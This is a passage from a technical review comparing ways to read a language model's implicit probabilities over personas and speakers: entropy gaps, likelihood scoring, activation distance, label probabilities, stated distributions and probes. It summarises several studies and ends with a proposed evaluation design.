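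The *entropy gap* compares how uncertain the model is while reading a text in two different roles. The entropy of a forecast is the surprise the model expects at the next token, so it is low when one token has nearly all the probability. If $H_e(\text{text}_g)$ is the average entropy over the tokens of *g*'s summaries when the model reads them in role *e*, the gap for a persona *p* is

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

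The *log-likelihood ratio* is likelihood scoring with two candidates. For a text *x* that the model wrote in role *p*, it is $\log q_p(x) - \log q_{\text{Asst}}(x)$, where $q_p$ is the model's output distribution in that role. The ratio is large for the dragon and the pirate and near zero for the librarian and the professor.

The *activation distance* is the length of the persona vector, $\lVert \bar h_p - \bar h_{\text{Asst}} \rVert$. Here $\bar h_p$ is the average residual stream at layer 5 (of 80) when the prompt assigns role *p*.

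With the Assistant as judge, these quantities went together across the 22 writers:

| Pair of measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Claim rate and activation distance | −0.88 |
| Claim rate and entropy gap | −0.81 |
| Activation distance and entropy gap | +0.66 |
| Activation distance and log-likelihood ratio | +0.73 |

The further a role's activations are from the Assistant's, the more the role outperforms the Assistant at predicting the role's own text, and the less often the Assistant says it wrote that text. In an initial test with ten of the writers, the rate at which the Assistant claimed the text ranged from 0.89 for the librarian to 0.05 for the pirate.

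These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 22 personas. The 95% confidence interval for −0.88 runs from about −0.95 to −0.73, and the one for +0.66 from about 0.33 to 0.85. Layer 5 also gave the strongest correlations of any layer. At the weakest layers, distance correlated at 0.58 with the log-likelihood ratio and at −0.74 with the claim rate.

The author doesn't report the correlation between the claim rate and the log-likelihood ratio, which would directly compare asking the model with likelihood scoring. Their correlations with activation distance only limit it to between about −0.97 and −0.32, so the two measures could agree almost perfectly or rather weakly.

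A correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If the claim rate were a posterior probability that the Assistant rather than the persona wrote the text, the log-odds of "Me" would fall by one nat for every nat of the log-likelihood ratio, but a fall of a tenth of a nat per nat could give the same correlation. The results show that the readouts rank the personas similarly, but not that their probabilities match.

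### The pirate and the dragon

The agreement breaks down when the model judges in a distinctive role. Judging as the pirate, it gave "Me" a probability of 0.97 for the dragon's summaries, but judging as the dragon, it gave "Me" only 0.30 for the pirate's. The imbalance was similar for the dragon and the poet, with 0.96 when the dragon judged the poet's summaries and 0.18 when the poet judged the dragon's.

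The claim rates can't be shares of one distribution over authors. The pirate judge claimed the dragon's summaries at a rate of 0.97. Every writer's summaries got their highest claim rate from the judge in the same role, so the dragon judge's rate for them was at least 0.97, and the two rates add up to at least 1.94. Each role prompt creates a different context, so the claim rates for one text need not add up to one.

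Unequal rates alone are easy to explain. If pirates say "arr" and dragons never do, one "arr" rules out the dragon, while a text without it could come from either. The 0.97 is harder to explain. Suppose the judge is deciding whether the pirate or the dragon wrote a text, and has accurate likelihoods for both. Over many texts by the dragon, its average posterior for the pirate can't exceed its prior for the pirate, because texts are, on average, evidence for their real author.

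Suppose, for example, that the lawyer writes formally 90% of the time and the teenager 10%. A judge with equal priors will give the lawyer a probability of 90% after a formal message and 10% after a casual one. Since only one in ten of the teenager's messages is formal, the lawyer's average probability on them is 18%, well below the prior of 50%. To average 97% on the dragon's texts, the pirate judge would need a prior of at least 97% that it wrote them.

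The author tested three possible explanations of the claim rates:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| $H_e(\text{text}_g) - H_g(\text{text}_g)$ | The judge with the writer |
| $-H_e(\text{text}_g)$ | Nothing, only how predictable the judge finds the text |
| $H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_g) - H_e(\text{text}_g)$ | The judge with the Assistant |

The comparison with the writer worked for judges close to the Assistant, with correlations of −0.81 for the professor and −0.76 for the librarian. It failed for the pirate, the dragon and Shakespeare, for whom the comparison with the Assistant worked best. Activation distance between judge and writer also correlated only weakly with the claim rate, averaging −0.26 across judges. For the conspiracy theorist the correlation was +0.29, meaning that judge tended to claim texts by more distant writers.

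A test of whether these measures could predict new data left out one judge at a time. A rule based on the judge's distance from the Assistant chose between the second and third measures, and a line fitted to the other judges predicted the missing claim rates. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the real rates, which is clearly above zero but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

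### Is the model comparing itself with the Assistant?

The author suggests that the model runs a likelihood-ratio test. When playing a pirate, it would compare whether the pirate or the Assistant is the more likely source of a text, even if a dragon wrote it. A dragon's prose is much more like a pirate's than the Assistant's, so the model answers "Me". This would explain the 0.97 without an extreme prior.

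The best evidence for this comes from replacing the Assistant in the third measure with each of the 22 other personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 references. A random reference would rank in the top three 13% of the time. But a ranking doesn't show how far behind the others were. If the librarian persona did nearly as well, the real reference might be ordinary prose rather than the Assistant.

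That suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a model playing a pirate may say "Me" to anything sufficiently theatrical. The claim rates fit this, since judges close to the Assistant mostly claimed one another's texts and distinctive judges did the same among themselves. Theatrical text makes the Assistant uncertain, so a measure that includes the Assistant's entropy would predict the answers even if the model never compared two hypotheses. But this explanation is incomplete, because the dragon judge mostly rejected the pirate's summaries, which are surely theatrical.

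Entropy is also a poor substitute for likelihood. A forecast of 90% "the" and 10% "ye" has an entropy of 0.33 nats whichever word follows. The surprise is 0.11 nats if the word is "the" and 2.30 if it is "ye". A likelihood ratio uses only the surprise, so repeating the analysis with log-likelihoods would test the idea much better.

The author argues that the Assistant has a special position because persona vectors are displacements from it, so the model can reach the Assistant by undoing the displacement but has no such route to an arbitrary writer. But researchers chose the Assistant as the reference point, and they could have written the same activations as displacements from a librarian persona. Post-training may well make the Assistant a real default, but measuring persona vectors from it isn't evidence that it does.

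The theory also doesn't cover the Assistant's own judgments, since comparing the Assistant with itself always gives zero. When tried as a reference for the judges closest to the Assistant, the base model ranked between 11th and 19th.

One experiment changed activations in layers 0 to 28 along a direction related to entropy while the Assistant judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 by people. Pushing every token toward low entropy raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99 for both sets, and pushing the other way lowered it to about 0.05. Changing only the tokens before the summary raised the probability for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Changing only the summary's tokens, in either direction, lowered the probability for the model's own summaries.

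Activity related to entropy affects the answer, but mostly from outside the text being judged. Most people would expect a comparison of likelihoods to happen within that text. The author thinks the model may keep a running average over the context. The experiment didn't test whether the model uses the Assistant as its alternative, so the evidence for that remains correlational, and it comes from a single model. No single probe the author tried had a correlation above about 0.6 with the probability of "Me", so a direction can strongly affect an answer but predict it only moderately well.

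*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* calls the Bayesian account speculative, which seems right. The comparison with the Assistant usefully describes how this model judges authorship in distinctive roles, but it is weaker evidence that the model holds a posterior over personas. A model with such a posterior should also be able to assign some probability to a dragon having written the dragon's text.

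### Label probabilities and repeated answers

Other comparisons of readouts concern opinions, sentences or hidden facts instead of speakers. They are still informative, because the procedures are the same.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) report the closest agreement in an appendix to *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They told OLMo-2-7B to answer survey questions as a member of a demographic group, then compared the probabilities of the answer options with how often the model chose each one when they ran each question 100 times. The average *Wasserstein distance* between the two distributions, which measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one into the other, was 0.034. For comparison, random answers were 0.25 away from those of real people.

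That is about as close as the two methods could get. With an even split between two options, 100 runs would miss the true share by about 0.04 on average through chance alone. But the two methods used the same prompt and the runs were draws from the same probabilities, so this agreement is unsurprising and mostly shows that nothing went wrong in the formatting.

### Stated distributions and label probabilities

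Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found much larger differences. In a preliminary test, they told models to simulate a biased coin and gave them its probability of heads. The probabilities the models assigned to the labels "H" and "T" were far from the given probabilities. The same models did well when they stated the distribution or wrote a sequence of 30 flips.

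In the main experiment, the models estimated how groups such as Democrats or women had answered survey questions. The score, where lower is better, is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true distributions. For example, an estimate of 80–20 scores 0.2 if the truth is 60–40.

| | Stated distribution | Sequence of 30 answers | Label probabilities | Label probabilities, rescaled |
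|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not measured | not measured |

Giving every option the same probability scores 0.363, and the raw label probabilities did worse than that. Meister and colleagues found that they put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Changing the temperature to flatten them corrected most of the problem for the two OpenAI models but very little of it for Llama. GPT-4's label probabilities evidently contained a good deal of information about the groups but were much too extreme.

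The sequences did worse than the stated distributions for every model. Some of the difference comes from the sequences' length, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would score 0.115. Meister and colleagues attribute the rest to a gap between the information a model has about a population and its ability to simulate that population.

Their target was the opinions of real people, so the results are hard to apply to a model's implicit weights. A model might correctly state that 60% of a group chose the first answer, yet choose that answer 95% of the time when it speaks as a member. The stated distribution would then describe the group more accurately than the model's own answers do, but it wouldn't match the model's behavior. Anyone using a stated distribution over speakers has to decide whether they want to estimate the makeup of a real group or the behavior of the model.

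*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) reports the opposite ranking. On text about financial markets, probabilities of whole phrases did better than numbers the same model printed. The main difference seems to be that Dixon first groups phrases with the same meaning and fits a curve that converts their probabilities into probabilities of the underlying states, then tests the result on new cases. This fits the improvement that rescaling gave GPT-4. The two studies suggest that token probabilities often contain more information than their raw values show, and that comparing uncalibrated readouts mostly measures differences in their scales.

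### Asking and measuring

An older study seems to contradict the finding that asking works best. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared a model's predictions with its answers to questions about them. For example, they could give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and read the probabilities of "is" and "are", or they could quote the words and ask which word was most likely to come next. If the model reported its predictions perfectly, the probabilities would be the same both times.

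Hu and Levy tested six models, all from 2022 or earlier, and found that asking a model to judge words or sentences doesn't give the same results as measuring its probabilities directly. Direct measurement nearly always gave equal or better results, and the correlation between the two methods weakened as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. They conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. The models are far out of date, but the distinction between a model's answers and its probabilities is still useful.

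The findings of Meister and colleagues don't contradict those of Hu and Levy, because Hu and Levy's direct method used a different kind of probability. Meister and colleagues measured the probability that the model would answer a question with "A" or "B". Hu and Levy would count that as asking the model, and they scored their own question prompts the same way. Their direct method used the probability of the text itself, as likelihood scoring and continuation sampling do. The probability of an answer label should therefore be grouped with the model's stated answers, even though it is a log-probability.

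The probabilities a model states when asked can disagree a lot with those it assigns to text. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) gave models short scenarios and asked how probable an outcome was, such as a woman with sensitive skin getting sunburned if she sunbathes. They also computed the probability each model assigned to the sentence describing the outcome. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation between the two was only 0.16. The stated probabilities had a correlation of −0.28 with *perplexity*, a measure that corrects for sentence length and is lower for more predictable text. The model's stated probabilities were very consistent over five runs, so random variation in its answers can't explain the weak agreement.

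The wording of the sentences can probably explain this result, since a sentence that describes a likely event in unusual words is improbable. Wording should affect likelihood scoring for speakers less, because that method compares the same words under different personas. The result is therefore better evidence against ranking *different* texts by probability than against using likelihoods to compare speakers.

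### One belief behind many answers

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which tested whether a single hidden number could explain a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, pairs of conditions from social science experiments, and games of Werewolf. For each pair of conditions, the model had to predict which would produce the higher average result. Werewolf is the closest to identifying a speaker, because the model has to judge from a transcript of the players' arguments whether one of them is secretly the werewolf.

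Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out, or whether to accept a bet that pays two points if the player is the werewolf and costs one if not. If *z* is the model's degree of belief, Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of a decision *j* follows

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where the *logit* of a probability is its log-odds. They fitted the constants on some cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from one group of answers and used it to predict the others.

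For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, asking once for a numerical probability was enough to get over 90% of this improvement over chance, but a single number was a much poorer summary in weak models.

The weaker models also applied different thresholds depending on the wording. A two-to-one bet is worth taking above a probability of 33.3%, and the same threshold applies if missing a werewolf is twice as bad as making a false accusation. These models often required more confidence before betting, so their answers could imply different probabilities even if the underlying belief was the same.

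This is good evidence that asking a strong model for a number is worthwhile. But all 16 measurements were answers to questions about a case, and none used likelihoods, sampled continuations or probes. The answers could agree perfectly with one another even if the model's continuations weighted the candidates differently.

Smolin and Wilder also found that the same model's beliefs differed between runs. They sampled five passages of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half the variation in the answers for one case depended on which passage the model had written. Two readouts can therefore disagree because the model reasoned before one and not the other, or reasoned differently before each.

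### What the differences look like

The methods can give different numbers for the same model even when the model is consistent. Suppose its implicit weight on the lawyer after "I shall be late" is 80%. A judge that makes mistakes could give 74%, likelihood scoring with equal priors would give 92%, and the label probability could be close to 100%.

With many texts, we can separate some of the causes. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities that two readouts give the lawyer for text *i*, fit

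$$\text{logit}(a_i) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(b_i) + \text{error}_i$$

Perfect agreement means that α is 0, β is 1 and the errors are zero.

A difference in priors changes α. The log-odds for 92% and 80% are 2.48 and 1.39. They differ by 1.10, the logarithm of 3, because the teenager sends three messages for every one the lawyer sends. Likelihood scoring with equal priors, or a probe trained on equal numbers of texts by the teenager and the lawyer, would give log-odds that are 1.10 too high for every text.

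A difference in sharpness changes β. Sampling one-word answers at a temperature of 0.5 doubles their log-odds, so β is 2. Averaging log-likelihoods over 40 tokens with equal priors gives a β of 1/40. Post-training can also change sharpness through mode collapse, although it may change which personas the model favors too. Comparing a chat model's stated answer with its base model's continuations therefore compares two models as well as two methods.

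Methods can also disagree because of the candidate set, including how its members are worded. In an example of Dixon's, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, but after a change of prompt it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The leading phrase has changed, yet the two mean the same thing and still add up to 0.60. "Lawyer", "attorney" and "solicitor" could split a speaker's probability in the same way, so the experimenter should group them before comparing results.

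The readouts also change the context in different ways. Asking who wrote a text adds a question to it, likelihood scoring adds a description, and continuation sampling adds nothing. The form of the description affects how the model responds. Lutz and colleagues found that in four of five models, an interview format, in which the persona answers questions about gender and race, brought survey answers closer to those of real people than a direct instruction did. But the interview format also made models drop the persona more often. Under some prompts, Gemma 3 27B described itself as an AI in up to 100% of its self-descriptions. If a model ignores the description, the score it gives a text is weak evidence about the persona.

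Repeating one readout doesn't reveal any of these problems. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models state probabilities for 300 possible travel destinations, up to 20 times per prompt. Each model's leading destinations soon stabilized, but they differed between models, even between sizes of Llama. Changing the model's size affected the answers more than changing details of the prompt, such as the traveler's background. A stable answer can be specific to one model, so we would learn almost nothing about the methods by comparing a probe on one model with a stated answer from another.

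### The readouts side by side

| Readout | What it measures | Access it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized probability | The probability that the answering character states | A chat window | Round numbers, and confidence that is too high or too low |
| Label probability | How likely the model is to answer with each name | Probabilities of output tokens | Nearly all the weight on one answer |
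| Answer frequency | How often each name is the final answer, after any reasoning | A chat window and many runs | The same best guess in every run |
| Likelihood scoring | How well each candidate's description predicts the text | Log-probabilities of text the model didn't write | A wrong prior, or a caricature of the persona |
| Continuation sampling | Who speaks when the model continues the text | Many samples at temperature 1, and a judge | The judge's mistakes, and too few samples for rare speakers |
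| Linear probe | Whatever its training labels recorded | Internal activations | A prior copied from its training set |
| Activation distance | How far a role's activations are from the Assistant's | Internal activations | No conversion into a probability |

Round numbers slightly limit precision. Jhang cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence was mostly a multiple of five, so a small change in the evidence may not change the stated number.

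### A fair comparison

None of these studies applied all the main readouts to one model with speakers as the candidates. A future study could do this and compare how well each readout predicts what the model writes next.

1. Choose one model whose weights are available, a fixed list of candidates, and several hundred texts in the same format. Include texts that clearly identify their speaker and texts that could come from several.
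2. Generate several hundred continuations of each text at temperature 1, with nothing added to the text. Set half of them aside.
3. Apply every readout to the original texts. Each one has to give a weight $w_k(x)$ to every candidate *k*, and the weights for a text *x* must add up to one.
4. Use each set of weights to forecast the continuations that were set aside.

For *M* held-out continuations $y_m$ of texts $x_m$, the score is

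$$S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \sum_k w_k(x_m)\; p(y_m \mid x_m, k)$$

The inner sum is the mixture formula with the readout's weights. The last factor is the probability of the continuation when a prompt names candidate *k* as the speaker. Accurate weights score higher because average log-probability is highest when the forecast matches the true frequencies.

For example, the lawyer writes "cuz" as the next word after "I shall be late" 1% of the time, and the teenager does so 40% of the time. The model does so in 8.8% of its continuations.

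| Weights from the readout (lawyer, teenager) | Forecast for "cuz" | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 8.8% | −0.298 |
| 92%, 8% | 4.0% | −0.320 |
| 50%, 50% | 20.5% | −0.349 |

The correct weights score best, but the gap between the first two rows would reach two standard errors only with about 440 continuations. Fewer would be enough if the continuations were longer.

Two other scores help interpret the results. The first comes from using the same average weights for every text, which shows how well a forecaster can do without reading the text. The second is the average log-probability the model itself assigns to its continuations, and no forecast can have a higher expected score. If every readout scores far below that, the list of personas or their descriptions must be poor, and the differences between readouts matter less.

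The list also needs a category for everyone else, which would be safer to represent with a mixture of unrelated personas. Using the model's forecast with no speaker named would be a mistake, because a readout could then put all its weight on this category and get a perfect score without identifying anyone.

This score gives likelihood scoring an advantage, because the two rely on the model's probabilities under the same descriptions. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with a few simple traits chosen in advance, such as full punctuation or mentioning a meeting. They could estimate how often each persona shows each trait from separate texts that the model writes in that role. If likelihood scoring does better than the other methods on whole continuations but worse on traits, its advantage probably comes from the shared descriptions.

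The experimenter should evaluate every readout twice, once with its raw weights and once after using half of the *texts* to correct its α and β. A readout that improves a lot after correction has useful information on the wrong scale. One that stays poor lacks the information, or measures something unrelated to the continuations.

Continuation sampling has an advantage that no correction can remove, because it uses the process that the other methods try to predict. With enough samples and a good judge, it should be the most accurate, so we can instead use it as a unit for measuring the other methods' accuracy. When the lawyer's true share is 80%, an estimate from 20 continuations has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the model's stated probabilities are typically off by 9 points on such texts, one stated answer is about as accurate as 20 continuations, and the experimenter can decide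 whether that is accurate enough for the compute it takes.
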